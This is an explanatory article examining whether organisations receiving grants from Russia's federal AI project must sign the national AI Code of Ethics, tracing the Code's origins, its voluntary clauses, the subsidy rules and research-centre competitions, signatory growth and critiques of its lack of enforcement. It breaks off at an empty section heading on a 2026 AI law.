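# Signing Russia's AI Code of Ethics as a condition for state AI funding

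## The voluntary Code and the state programme that funds AI research

Russia's national Code of Ethics for artificial intelligence (the Code) is a set of principles for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. Companies, universities and research institutes first signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. Joining is voluntary, and the industry association behind the Code calls it non-binding. In the same year, the Russian state began funding AI research and development through a four-year federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" (the federal AI project). According to later reports, research centres and other organisations that take grants from the project have to sign the Code. Such a rule is a funding condition, meaning that an organisation must sign to apply for, receive or keep state money. The effect of such a rule depends on what signing commits an organisation to and which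 documents govern the money.

### Origins and first signatories

Vladimir Putin twice raised the idea of moral rules for AI at AI Journey, a yearly conference organised by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. In November 2019 he suggested that companies and the profession think about moral rules for dealings between people and AI, according to *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*, a report by the state news agency TASS. On 4 December 2020 he called for a moral and ethical code. *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, summarises that speech. Putin also announced six research centres for AI and information technology in the speech, but the summary does not connect them with the code.

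Putin wanted the industry to write its own rules, and it wrote the Code at his request. According to HSE University's account of the signing, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko recalled that Putin had entrusted the AI community with an "internal code of ethics". Soon after this request, on 8 December 2020, a speaker at a conference at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, announced that drafting was beginning on the President's behalf.

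The AI Alliance led the drafting of the Code. Its members in 2021 were Sberbank, Yandex, VK, the telecoms company MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. It worked with the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center for the Government of the Russian Federation, an expert body that serves the cabinet. In its announcement of the signing, the Alliance also said that the Presidential Administration had supported the work and that discussions had taken place at the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Civic Chamber. Chernyshenko said about 500 experts were involved.

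Several of these bodies also helped create or run the federal AI project. The Ministry of Economic Development runs it. The Analytical Center ran the competition for the project's research centres, and the Code's official website, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, lists Sergey Astakhov, a deputy head of the Center's department for those centres, as a member of the Code's oversight Commission. CNA reported that Sberbank drafted the first version of the project and that Sberbank's competence centre developed the final one. The same few institutions therefore produced both the Code and the funding programme. This overlap is not evidence that anyone wrote a funding condition, though it makes one easy to imagine.

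The first signatories were the Alliance's six members together with Skolkovo, Rostelecom, Rosatom, the security firm InfoWatch and the property platform Cian, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. HSE University's list includes more of the universities and research institutes that signed: HSE itself, ITMO University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, Innopolis University, MGIMO, the Kurchatov Institute and the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. At least one of these, ITMO, already had money from the federal AI project. It reported that its centre "Strong AI in Industry" had received a grant of more than 1 billion roubles (about $14 million) that same October. The timing alone does not show whether the grant was connected to the signature.

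### What the Code covers

The Code applies only to AI for civil purposes. It covers the ethical aspects of creating, introducing and using AI, but only where Russian legislation and technical regulation have not yet settled the matter, so its scope narrows as parliament passes laws on these issues.

The Code addresses a much wider range of people. The English text of the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* defines "AI actors" to include developers, customers, data suppliers, testers, manufacturers, operators and the people who write regulations and standards for AI. Foreign persons are also included if their systems operate in Russia or affect people there. A university laboratory that trains models is clearly an AI actor.

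The first part of the Code sets out six principles:

1. The main priority in developing AI is to protect the interests and rights of people, both collectively and as individuals.
2. Those who create and use AI should be conscious of their responsibility, and should take more care where the risks are greater.
3. Humans always answer for the consequences of using an AI system.
4. AI should serve its intended purpose and go where it will benefit people.
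5. The interests of developing AI stand above the interests of competition, so developers should compare systems fairly and warn each other of critical vulnerabilities.
6. Information about the capabilities and risks of AI should be as open and truthful as possible.

The detailed clauses under these headings differ in force. The Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, uses *должны* ("must" or "should") in some clauses, including those on obeying Russian law, protecting personal data and not letting anyone use AI to cause harm. It uses only *рекомендуется* ("it is recommended") in others, such as those on assessing a system's risks and telling users that they are dealing with a machine. The preamble, however, calls all the provisions "recommendations".

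### What "voluntary" means

Clause 2.1 of the Code's second part governs accession, the formal act of joining. It states that "Joining the Code is voluntary" and that by joining, AI actors "agree to follow its recommendations". The Russian text includes the phrase "on a voluntary basis" after "agree", which is missing from the 2021 English text. Under the same clause, joining the Code and following it "may be taken into account when providing support measures" and in other dealings with an AI actor or between AI actors.

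The Code is voluntary in that it does not oblige any organisation to sign. This leaves open what members owe and how others may use the fact of membership. An organisation that signs has agreed to something, even if that is a list of recommendations with no penalty for ignoring them. An organisation that is free under the Code to refuse can still lose a grant by refusing if the funder requires a signature.

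The sentence on support measures is the closest the Code comes to a funding condition, but it falls well short of one. It uses the word "may" and mentions no ministry, fund or programme. It also treats following the Code as relevant alongside joining it, so a funder could consider conduct as well as the signature. Even firmer wording would not have created a funding condition, because an industry association cannot write a ministry's grant rules. Still, the sentence showed from the first day that state support might one day depend on the Code, and any willing funder could cite it.

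A month after the signing, a Kommersant supplement (2021) described the Code as voluntary "for now" and added that compliance could become one of the criteria for support in future. Ruslan Ibragimov, a legal scholar at HSE University who helped draft the Code, expected its provisions to become part of technical standards and law. The Code's website still describes it as voluntary and non-binding. A later international edition, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, keeps the sentence on support but omits the references to Russian legislation and strategy.

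### The federal AI project

The programme goes back to October 2019, when Putin approved a national AI strategy to 2030 and ordered the government to draw up a federal project to go with it (Kremlin, *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation*, 2019). The project started on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger national programme, Digital Economy, and its first term ended on 31 December 2024.

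The main planning document for the federal AI project is its passport, the Russian government's *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект" национальной программы "Цифровая экономика Российской Федерации"* (2020). Dated 27 August 2020, it fixes the project's aims, expected results and budget. The stated goal is that businesses and citizens use products and services built on mostly Russian AI technology. Oksana Tarasenko, a deputy minister of economic development, headed the project. Chernyshenko, the deputy prime minister who spoke for the government when the Code was signed fourteen months later, supervised it in the cabinet.

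The passport budget was 36.3 billion roubles over four years, of which 29.4 billion was federal money. Sberbank had asked for 120 billion in its first draft.

| What the project pays for | Total, billion roubles | Of which federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot projects that test AI in priority industries, through the Skolkovo Foundation | 10.3 | 5.3 |
| AI research centres, at least six each year | 7.3 | 5.7 |
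| Grants to small firms and open-source developers, and an accelerator | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| AI hardware | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Education and training | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Hackathons, publicity, standards, monitoring, security research | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The research centres take about a fifth of the total, so a funding condition could also apply to other recipients, which get their money through different channels. Small firms apply to a state fund for small innovative enterprises. Pilot projects go through the Skolkovo Foundation, which supports customers who try out an AI product. The passport required a separate government resolution in 2021 to set the rules for each of these subsidies and for the research centres' subsidy. A duty to sign the Code could therefore apply to some kinds of recipient and not others.

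The Digital Economy programme expired in December 2024. The Data Economy national project for 2025–2030 replaced it, and the federal AI project continues as part of it, according to *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025). Conditions in the old subsidy rules may not have carried over, so evidence from 2022, for example, does not establish which conditions apply to a grant made in 2026.

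Neznamov and colleagues still describe the Code as non-binding, with companies free to join. They know the subject well but are not neutral, since all three work for Sberbank and Andrey Neznamov chairs the Code's Commission. They also report that when Putin revised the national strategy in February 2024, the new measures included binding requirements to introduce AI as a condition of receiving subsidies. The Russian state is evidently willing to use funding conditions to steer AI policy, but this condition concerns the use of AI, not signing an ethics code.

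### Ethics in the passport, and the TASS report

Ethics appears in the 2020 passport in two places. One is a yearly public forum on the ethics of using AI, meant to identify the main questions. The other is the list of subjects for the research centres, which includes the ethical aspects of AI alongside "strong" AI (systems with general, human-like abilities) and trustworthy system software. The passport contains no code of ethics and no duty to sign one. The government adopted the passport three months before Putin's call of December 2020, so any duty to sign this Code would have to come from a later document.

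Kommersant reported in a supplement that the national strategy and the federal AI project already provided for drafting the Code. But the project's August 2020 passport included only a public discussion of ethics, as did the version the government approved in December 2020, according to CNA's summary. Perhaps the newspaper was using a later revision, or it may have counted the discussion as groundwork for a code.

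TASS, which hosted the signing, made a stronger-sounding claim in its report of 26 October 2021, which stated that the Code "will become part of" the federal AI project and of Russia's strategy for developing the information society. This is good evidence that someone involved meant, on the day, to tie the Code to the state programme, but little evidence of anything more specific. The sentence is in the future tense, with no official quoted and no order or resolution cited, and the same report states that joining is voluntary.

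The phrase could mean several different things. The ministry might count the Code among the project's achievements, which would make sense if the Code was signed at the forum planned in the project's passport (a guess based on the similar names). The government might add a reference to the Code to the project's documents, which would give officials a task but not change what grant holders must do. Or it might require the organisations it funds to sign. Only the last would be a funding condition, and it would have to be written into a text that binds recipients, such as the subsidy rules, the terms of a competition or the grant agreement.

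## Which state funding required a signature

The reported requirement that AI grant holders sign the Code remains unverified. No decree, competition notice or official statement imposing it has come to light. The evidence for it is a close overlap between the organisations that won money and those that signed. A few official measures resemble a signing rule but are something else. If such a duty exists, it is most likely in the government's amended subsidy rules for AI research centres or in the grant agreements under those rules, but whether either mentions the Code is unconfirmed.

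A funding condition can take effect at three points. An entry condition bars non-signatories from applying, so even the losing applicants are on the register. An award condition requires only the winners to sign, before the funder concludes a grant agreement with them. A continuing duty is a term of the grant agreement that requires the recipient to join by a set date or to remain a member, and a recipient that fails to do so breaches the contract.

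An entry condition would normally appear in the competition notice, where any applicant can read it, but a continuing duty can be written into a contract that only the two parties see. A funder might also give signatories a few extra points in the scoring, as the Code's clause on support measures would allow. That would be a preference, since an organisation could still win without signing.

### Subsidy rules older than the Code

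In January 2021, Russia's Ministry of Economic Development posted the first seven drafts of the project's subsidy rules online for an anti-corruption review. According to the ministry's *Draft Resolutions have been Prepared Concerning the Allocation of 16.5 Billion Rubles* (2021), they covered the following spending.

| Money for | Paid through | Planned for 2021–2023, billion roubles | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
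| AI research centres | Analytical Center | 5.2 | Decree 1120, 5 July 2021 |
| Small firms and open-source developers | State fund for small innovative enterprises | 5.1 | Decree 456, 27 March 2021 |
| Pilot projects | Skolkovo Foundation | 3.9 | Draft, January 2021 |
| School and student projects, further education | University 20.35 | 0.9 | Draft, January 2021 |
| Centre of expertise for running the project | Analytical Center | 0.7 | Draft, January 2021 |
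| Hackathons and lectures | Russia – Country of Possibilities | 0.5 | Draft, January 2021 |
| Publicity to raise trust in AI | National Priorities | 0.2 | Draft, January 2021 |

The numbers and dates of the two final decrees come from order 2715-r of the Russian government (2023), which later increased both subsidies. Another government decree, No. 798 of 27 May 2021, set the rules for grants to develop degree programmes in AI and to train university teachers.

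All these texts are older than the Code, which nobody could sign before 26 October 2021, so their original versions could not have required a signature. If the requirement exists, it came later, through an amendment, the documents for a later competition or the terms of a grant agreement.

The January drafts show that the state initially wanted each research centre, by 2024, to produce six papers a year at top AI conferences, six articles in leading journals, one software framework and four courses or seminars, and to have at least one industrial partner. None of the targets concerned a centre's own conduct.

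One of the seven subsidies is directly connected to the Code. It paid for the centre of expertise at the Analytical Center, which organised the forum where the Code was signed, according to *Regulatory*, a page of Russia's national AI portal. The federal AI project therefore helped to fund the organisers of the signing, which would be enough to explain the TASS report that the Code would "become part of" the project.

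### The first round of research centres

The competition opened on 15 July 2021. Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021) gives the budget as 5.4 billion roubles, while Made in Russia's *Universities and organizations will receive grants to fund their AI research centers* gives 4.1 billion for 2021 to 2023. The larger figure probably includes 2024, the last year of the grants.

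Applicants needed an industrial partner to help choose the centre's research topics and pay for part of the work. The universities publicised this requirement, and ITMO University called it the key condition for applying. ITMO's partner was Gazprom Neft, a member of the AI Alliance.

The result was public by 6 October. RUSSOFT's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021), from the Russian software industry's association, reported that 36 organisations had taken part and that a working group of 16 experts under Chernyshenko had picked six:

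- HSE University
- ITMO University
- Innopolis University
- the Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS)
- the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT)
- the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech)

Each would get up to 1 billion roubles through 2024. With money from outside the budget, the total came to 7 billion.

The Code opened for signature twenty days later, so signing it could not have been a condition of entering this round. It is only slightly more plausible that signing was a condition of receiving a grant. Officials would have had to withhold the grant agreements until after the ceremony, and ITMO University described its grant as already received when it reported on the signing. A continuing duty fits the dates better, since the parties could have included one in the original agreement or added it later.

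All six winners signed on the first day. HSE's account of the ceremony names five, and RUSSOFT's *Russia's Leading IT Companies Adopt the National Code of Ethics* (2021) adds Skoltech. The six also appear together near the top of the AI Alliance's list of signatories from November 2023. The accounts of the ceremony mention only two other universities or institutes, MGIMO and the Kurchatov Institute, so six of the eight academic signatories known from that day had just won a grant from the federal AI project.

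This is the best evidence of a link between the money and the signature, but it isn't strong. The Analytical Center was involved in both the competition and the Code, so its staff could easily have asked the winners to sign, and new grant holders would have had little reason to refuse. But the winners are also six of the country's best-known AI institutions, and anyone planning a launch would have invited them even without the grants. Knowing how many of the thirty losing applicants signed in the same months would help separate the two explanations.

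The winners' statements do not mention an obligation. ITMO's first vice-rector, Daria Kozlova, said that the university's work on strong AI called for ethical principles now. HSE University described the Code's norms as resting on "voluntary acceptance". *Ethics and Trusted AI*, a later HSE page about its research centre's ethical commitments, cites the 2021 signature and a declaration of principles that the university adopted in 2024, but presents neither as a term of the centre's grant. These omissions are only weak evidence against a requirement, because universities do not usually advertise that they were made to sign a code of ethics.

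### The later rounds

The second round is a better place to look for a signing condition. The organisers barred the first six winners from entering, so every successful applicant would be new to the programme, and some might not yet have signed the code.

Two state-backed bodies, the National Center for AI Development and the Analytical Center, presented the concept for this round on 22 March 2023. The non-profit organisation Digital Economy (which shares its name with the national programme) described it in *Представлена концепция отбора исследовательских центров в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023). The concept called for six more centres, each serving one sector, such as health care, farming, construction or transport. They were to create working products, since the planners thought the first centres had concentrated too much on fundamental research. Open questions included whether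 one organisation could bid for more than one centre and whether every sector should have a centre even if its candidates were weak. The Code was not among the settled terms or the open questions, although Sergey Astakhov of the Analytical Center, one of the officials explaining the concept, also sits on the Code's Commission and had as much reason as any official to bring up a signing rule. But the concept was presented seven months before the funding came, and the final competition papers may have included such a rule.

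Order 2715-r of 5 October 2023, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, provided 107.2 million roubles from the government's reserve fund to support six research centres through the Analytical Center that year. These were almost certainly the second-round centres, because the order refers to the same AI roadmap as the concept did. The Russian government counted a centre as supported once the centre had signed a grant agreement with the operator. The order does not mention the Code and leaves the terms of the agreements to Decree 1120. The roadmap, which the presidium of the government's commission on digital development approved on 7 December 2022, is newer than the Code and could refer to it. It is unclear whether the roadmap does so, and the content of the amended decree is equally uncertain.

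Chernyshenko has since described the second-round centres by field (medicine, transport, industry and smart cities) without naming them. Even with the names, the Alliance's November 2023 list gives no accession dates, so one could not tell a university that joined a week before its grant agreement from one that joined a year earlier out of interest.

HSE University's *AI Research Centre* lists seven winners in the third round, in 2025: the original six and Lomonosov Moscow State University. ITMO University reported that 19 organisations from ten regions applied, and that each winner got 676 million roubles for 2025 and 2026, or 4.7 billion in all. According to Skoltech (2025), industrial partners must cover at least 30 per cent of a centre's budget each year. The selection followed ten research priorities that scientists had agreed in 2024, including multi-agent systems and large foundation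 models.

A different body, the Skolkovo Foundation agency SAPFIR, coordinated this round. Decree 1120 sets the rules for a subsidy to the Analytical Center, so the third round probably rests on other rules, and a clause in the old decree may not have carried over. The new coordinator is still linked to the Code through the foundation, which was one of the first signatories. The AI Alliance also lists Sergey Izrailit, a deputy chairman of the foundation's board, as a member of the Commission.

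Six of the seven winners had been signatories since 2021, so a signing rule would not have affected them. The exception is Moscow State University, which was not on the Alliance's list in November 2023, nineteen months before it won. If it signed in the weeks around the award, that would suggest that signing was a condition of funding. If it took the money without ever signing, no such condition was enforced in that round. Whether either happened has not yet been established.

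Chernyshenko has spoken about the centres and the Code separately. In November 2025 he said that the federal project had selected 13 research teams and that a fourth round was coming, according to TASS's *Russia selected 13 research teams as part of federal project*. The number fits six teams from each of the first two rounds plus Moscow State University. He called the selection fair and did not mention the Code. In September 2026 he quoted the Code at a youth festival to say that people remain responsible for decisions they make on an AI system's advice. RT's report, *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026), does not mention grants.

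These omissions make an entry condition look unlikely in every round so far, but a continuing duty in the grant agreement remains quite possible. Official announcements and university news publicised the need for an industrial partner, so they would probably have publicised an entry condition about the Code as well. Their publishers would have had no particular reason to describe a clause deep in a grant agreement.

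### Start-ups, pilot projects and degree programmes

The reported requirement also extends to other organisations that take grants from the federal AI project. Here the evidence is thinner still.

The state fund for small innovative enterprises opened its first AI contests in July 2021, with grants of up to 4 million, 8 million and 20 million roubles depending on the programme, according to the Government of Tatarstan's *New contests to support Artificial Intelligence startups launched* (2021). These contests predate the Code, so applicants could not have been required to sign it. The fund was still paying out grants under Decree 456 in October 2023, when order 2715-r gave it another 821 million roubles for at least 16 small firms. The order sets no ethics condition, though the detailed terms would be in other documents. A month later, the fund was not on the Alliance's list of signatories,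 and it seems unlikely that it would require applicants to sign a code it had not signed itself.

The Skolkovo Foundation has supported pilot projects since 2021. In one year it chose five winners from 40 applications, according to *Development*, another page of the national AI portal. One winner was a marine research unit of Moscow State University. Neither the unit nor the university was on the November 2023 list. The award would be a counterexample if it came before that date, but the page does not give the year.

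The grants for degree programmes also started before the Code. A signing rule would have had little relevance to other parts of the project. The subsidies for publicity, hackathons and student projects each went to a single organisation chosen in advance by the government, so the rule would have bound that organisation and perhaps no others. Another 250 million roubles under order 2715-r went to the Ministry of Digital Development for building datasets, with no outside grant holder named.

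It is safe to conclude that none of the programmes required a signature when they began in 2021. The record isn't sufficient to sort the programmes by whether they have required one since then.

The register of signatories does not establish which grants required a signature either. By November 2023 it included the universities of Tomsk and the Far East, dozens of small software companies, and the Volgograd puppet theatre and planetarium. Some organisations clearly joined for reasons other than funding, since a puppet theatre is unlikely to have needed to keep an AI research grant. A grant holder's name on the list is therefore weak evidence that the grant required it to sign.

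### Measures that resemble a signing rule

Russia attaches at least one AI requirement to subsidies, but it is separate from signing the code. *Regulatory* lists a presidential instruction to require businesses that receive federal subsidies to become more efficient and use modern technology, including AI. The same policy appeared in the revised national strategy of February 2024.

The instruction covers any subsidised business, so it could apply to a farm or a machine-tool factory that has never developed an AI system. Such a business would comply by using AI, and signing the Code would not count. A research centre that builds AI with a state grant already does what the instruction is meant to encourage. The same page describes the Code in a separate section, but someone summarising the page quickly could still confuse the two, since both involve AI and the state, and the instruction makes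 subsidies conditional.

Plans to certify AI systems could cause a similar mix-up. At a conference in October 2023, S. A. Zakharova, an official of the presidential office that deals with information technology, said that the next stage after the Code would be to certify AI systems for safety, trustworthiness and ethics. Pankova (2023), in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, reports her saying that certification would be partly voluntary and partly mandatory. "Mandatory" referred to this future check on AI systems, not to joining the Code or to the terms of any grant.

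State bodies also joined the code, but as public authorities, not as applicants for grants. A list the AI Alliance published in March 2024 has 41 federal bodies, including the Treasury, the tax service and the fisheries agency, and 17 regional and local ones. *Regulatory* gives 44 federal and 19 regional bodies for 2024. By March 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) had added a heading for courts. The number of agencies with little connection to AI research suggests that someone in government encouraged them to join.

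The 2024 list includes one body that matters for funding, the Ministry of Economic Development, which runs the federal AI project. The Analytical Center had also joined by November 2023. Their signatures commit both bodies to follow the Code's recommendations in their own work with AI, and make it more natural for them to favour other signatories. However, a ministry's signature cannot bind a university.

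## How far the requirement made the Code binding

Even a rule that every grant holder must sign would make the Code binding only in some senses of the word.

A text is legally enforceable when a court or regulator can make people follow it whether or not they agreed to. The Code is not legally enforceable, since no known law turns its recommendations into duties. Some clauses repeat existing legal duties, such as protecting personal data, but those duties apply to organisations with or without the Code.

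A grant agreement can also make a text enforceable. If the recipient breaks a promise it made to the funder about the Code, the funder can stop the money or claim it back. The wording determines what counts as a breach. A university that promises to *join* the Code fulfils that clause by joining, whatever its laboratories do afterwards. A promise to *follow* the Code is much broader because it covers the laboratories' later work.

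Even if no contract mentions the Code, applicants may also feel pressure to sign it because they expect officials to prefer signatories.

The claim that the funding condition made the Code binding rests on four premises: recipients had to sign, they could not easily do without the money, signing created definite duties, and someone checks whether recipients meet those duties and can punish a breach. If the first two hold, recipients could not easily refuse to sign, but the Code's content binds them only if the other two hold as well.

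### The pressure to sign

No document supports the first premise, and the 2025 competition for research centres provides some evidence against it. Lomonosov Moscow State University was the only winner that had not signed by November 2023, and it was still missing from the AI Alliance's register in October 2025, about four months after the award. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that winners must sign before they receive a grant. It is compatible with a looser rule, because a grant agreement might allow a year or more for joining, and the register seems to leave out organisations that joined through an association. By April 2026 the dean of the university's journalism faculty sat on one of the Code's working groups, but these groups are also open to outsiders.

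The second premise is more plausible. A centre in the first round could get up to 1 billion roubles, and few university laboratories could find that much elsewhere. A start-up may depend even more on a grant of 4 million roubles. Still, 30 of the 36 organisations in the first competition had to manage without the money.

A better objection is that signing is so small a burden that an organisation's need for the money hardly matters. An organisation that would sign to get a billion roubles might also sign to get a place on stage at a forum. So even if an organisation signed for the money, it may not have signed unwillingly. No organisation is known to have refused to sign and lost a grant.

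### What a signatory has to do

The second part of the Code deals with how it works in practice. These are its implementation clauses in the AI Alliance's international edition.

| Subject | What the clause provides | What it asks of a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics officer | Signatories appoint an officer who is responsible for implementing the Code and acts as contact person, "and/or" set up an internal ethics commission | An appointment, preferably on joining or within two months |
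| The Commission | A central body considers applications and keeps the register | Nothing |
| Register | A public website lists the organisations that have joined | One application |
| Methods | Guidelines and checklists help signatories comply | Encouragement to develop them |
| Set of practices | Signatories can collect good and bad examples of how to solve ethical problems, with public access | Nothing compulsory |

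Appointing an ethics officer is the only step in the Code that an outsider could easily verify, and the deadline for it is only a recommendation. A grant holder could meet all the formal requirements by sending in an application and naming a member of staff as its ethics officer. The Code does not require it to report to anyone or submit its systems for review.

Not all signatories have an ethics officer either. S. A. Zakharova, the presidential official who spoke about certification in October 2023, said that every signatory organisation had one, according to Pankova. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) repeats the claim in the present tense, but it was out of date by then. In September 2024 the Alliance had admitted a class of "associate" signatories, who declare support for the Code but take no part in the system of ethics officers or the work of the Commission.

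The ethical principles in the first part are more demanding, but a breach would often be hard to prove. Signatories should give ethics as much attention as a system's risk warrants and supervise the system to a degree that depends on its purpose, so two laboratories could do very different things and both claim to comply. The bluntest clause prohibits any use of an AI system capable of purposefully harming people, property or the environment, but few civil research projects would come close to breaching it.

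The vagueness of the Code's recommendations is the weakest point in the argument that the requirement made it binding. A contract can turn a recommendation into an obligation, but "we recommend that you assess the risks" remains vague even after a university has promised to follow it. The funder would have to specify in the agreement what counts as compliance, and no such standard has come to light.

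### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

The Commission, set up in 2022, is the obvious candidate to check compliance, but signatories have a large say in who sits on it. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, told the conference Pankova reported on that a general meeting of ethics officers had formed it. A vote to re-elect it took place in July 2024. The 23 members listed on the Code's site in April 2026 include employees of Sberbank, Yandex and two universities that hold research-centre grants, HSE University and ITMO University.

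Sergey Astakhov, the Analytical Center official responsible for research centres, is the closest known link between the Commission and the grants. An official in his position could learn which centres had ignored the Code and mention it to colleagues when they choose the next grant winners. There is no evidence that he has done so, and the Code gives him no power over the grants.

One of the Commission's working groups is responsible for setting compliance criteria and assessing signatories against them. According to the AI Alliance, the group's members come from the Skolkovo Foundation, Sberbank, the software firm Naumen, the Internet Development Institute, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and Bauman Moscow State Technical University. MIPT is itself a grant holder. Astakhov belongs to a different group, which collects good practices.

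The Code's site has a heading for the assessment group's documents, but no finding against a named signatory is known. The better-known publications are all guidance. Global Digital Forum lists ethical declarations on generative AI and other subjects, guidelines on digital replicas, recommender systems and autonomous transport, a code for health care, and a white paper on 42 issues that more than 90 experts helped to write. Members of the public can use the site to report unethical uses of AI to the Commission. They are promised a reply, but not an investigation or a penalty.

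The Code has no procedure for expelling a signatory, and there is no known case of an expulsion.

Sergey Nakvasin, director of the National Center for AI Development, made the strongest claim that the Code was enforced, at the same 2023 conference. He said that the government exercised "special control" through indexes and ratings of companies and federal bodies to make sure they put ethical principles into practice. A poor rating could embarrass a company or a ministry. But Nakvasin did not connect the ratings with grants, although his centre had presented the plans for the second round of research centres seven months earlier.

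Other officials have used softer language. At the mass signing in September 2024, Tatiana Matveeva, head of the presidential office for information technology, said only that she hoped signatories would follow the Code's basic principles.

If a university's grant agreement required it only to join the Code, it could lose the money for failing to join, but not for ignoring the Code afterwards. If the agreement required it to follow the Code, the funder would have to show that the university had broken a recommendation, with no known ruling from the Commission to rely on. There is no known case of a university losing a grant on either ground. The more realistic risk is losing the next competition, because the Code allows funders to consider both membership and conduct. The original six research centres all had to compete again in 2025, so they had good reason to stay on friendly terms with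 the people who run the programme.

### Why the number of signatories grew

The Code has gained more than a thousand signatories since 2021.

| Date | Total | Of which foreign |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 30 | not stated |
| End of 2022 | over 160 | not stated |
| October 2023 | over 250 | 19 |
| Mid-2024 | over 400 | not stated |
| 18 September 2024 | 820 | 27 |
| June 2025 | over 900 | over 80 |
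| April 2026 | 1,294 | not stated |

Research centres can account for little of this growth. The federal AI project had selected 13 research teams by November 2025, equal to about one per cent of the later total of signatories. Grants to small firms are the only part of the project that might have produced many signatures.

The biggest jump in signatories came on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at a technology congress, according to the AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024). The new total was 820, or 397 without them, but the Alliance had announced more than 400 signatories that summer. So a few of the 423 may have been duplicates, but nearly all were new.

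Most of the signatories probably never signed anything themselves. Only ten Russian organisations signed separately, including PIX Robotics, Omega and Intelligent Analytics. The other 413 or so seem to have joined as associate signatories through two trade bodies, RUSSOFT and the Association of Laboratories for the Development of Artificial Intelligence.

The AI Alliance's published register supports this reading. In November 2024 its numbering stopped at 325, and it listed each of the two associations as a single entry. Adding the 413, the 27 foreign signatories and the 63 state bodies that the Alliance listed elsewhere gives 828, close to the official 820.

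No known list names the associates, so it is impossible to say how many held grants. Some may well have, since RUSSOFT represents software companies. But associate status would be a poor way to satisfy a funder, because the company's own name would not appear in the register. The mass signing seems much more likely to have come from a recruitment drive by the associations than from a grant rule.

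The next year's register is harder to interpret. By October 2025 the numbering had reached 453. Most of the new entries were small companies, many with "neuro" or "AI" in their names, and two were sole traders. Businesses like these apply for start-up grants, so a funding condition might have brought them in. But the trade associations also recruit such businesses, and three more associations joined in September 2025 at an event where 73 organisations signed. Comparing the new entries with the lists of grant winners would help show which explanation is right.

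Many of the other signatories joined through signing campaigns. Neznamov counted 12 rounds in 2022 alone, and organisers often held the ceremonies at regional forums and industry events. Nine organisations joined at an economic forum in Blagoveshchensk in May 2024, with the region's digital minister taking part (AI Alliance's *AEF 2024* (2024)). The register has a run of names from that region, including a soybean research institute. A week later, seven more participants, most of them universities, signed at a university awards ceremony in Moscow. Clusters like these match the dates of conferences better than those of any grant competition.

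Foreign organisations are even less likely to have joined for Russian grants. In June 2025, 33 organisations from 22 countries signed at a forum in Nizhny Novgorod, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). The number of foreign signatories rose by more than 50 between September 2024 and June 2025, a large part of the total increase. These organisations may have wanted Russian partners or publicity. Their signing shows that the Code can attract members without a funding condition, although it is weak evidence of why a Russian university would sign.

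### Two accounts of a code without penalties

Neznamov and colleagues call the Code non-binding. They describe it as part of a "hybrid" system of laws, ethics and technical standards, meant to let the state protect the public without holding back innovation. Their survey of Russian AI regulation mentions no rule that grant holders must sign the Code, and Neznamov would surely know of one, given his post. But he and his colleagues at Sberbank have an interest in presenting the Code as a success of voluntary self-regulation.

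Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime see the same lack of enforcement as a favour to industry. *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (*AI and Society*, 2022) draws on their 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. It concludes that large technology companies helped to remove concrete regulatory measures from the policy, leaving ethical principles that nobody could enforce. Papyshev and Yarime call this a "regulatory gift", which they think the government gave deliberately because it believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. The danger is "ethics washing", in which companies use ethical promises to look responsible without changing what they do.

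A remark by Neznamov in 2023 fits this critique rather well. He said that a working group had included some of a bill's original provisions in its recommendations on recommender services. Provisions proposed as law had thus become advice. But parliament did make some rules on the subject binding. A law of July 2023 obliges websites to disclose that they use recommender systems and to publish rules for them.

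The article was published online on 13 December 2022, before the second and third rounds of research centres, when the Code had about an eighth of its current signatories. It therefore cannot show whether a later grant rule gave the Code more force. Interviews are also better evidence of how a policy came about than of how signatories behave. But the article's central claim has held up, since the Code still has no penalties.

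The critics and the Sberbank authors agree that the Code is not legally enforceable but disagree about who benefits from it. A strict funding condition would weaken the claim that the Code is a gift, because it would give the state leverage over the organisations it funds. A condition that required only a signature would be consistent with that claim, because the Alliance would gain a member and the recipient would get its money without either having to change anything.

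### The Bank of Russia's code

The central bank took a different approach in July 2025, sending financial institutions its own Code of Ethics for AI in Finance, which it calls advisory. Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025) lists the code's principles as human-centricity, fairness, transparency, security and responsible risk management. Under the code, clients should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to refuse. Stanislav Korop, one of the bank's directors, described "soft regulation" as the best option for the Russian market at the current stage.

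The influence of an advisory code depends heavily on who issues it. The central bank's announcement includes no request for signatures, but a commercial bank may find this code harder to ignore than the national one because the central bank supervises it. The AI Alliance has no such authority over the organisations that signed the national code. A grant agency has some authority, but only over the organisations it funds and only through the terms it sets.

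### The AI law of 2026

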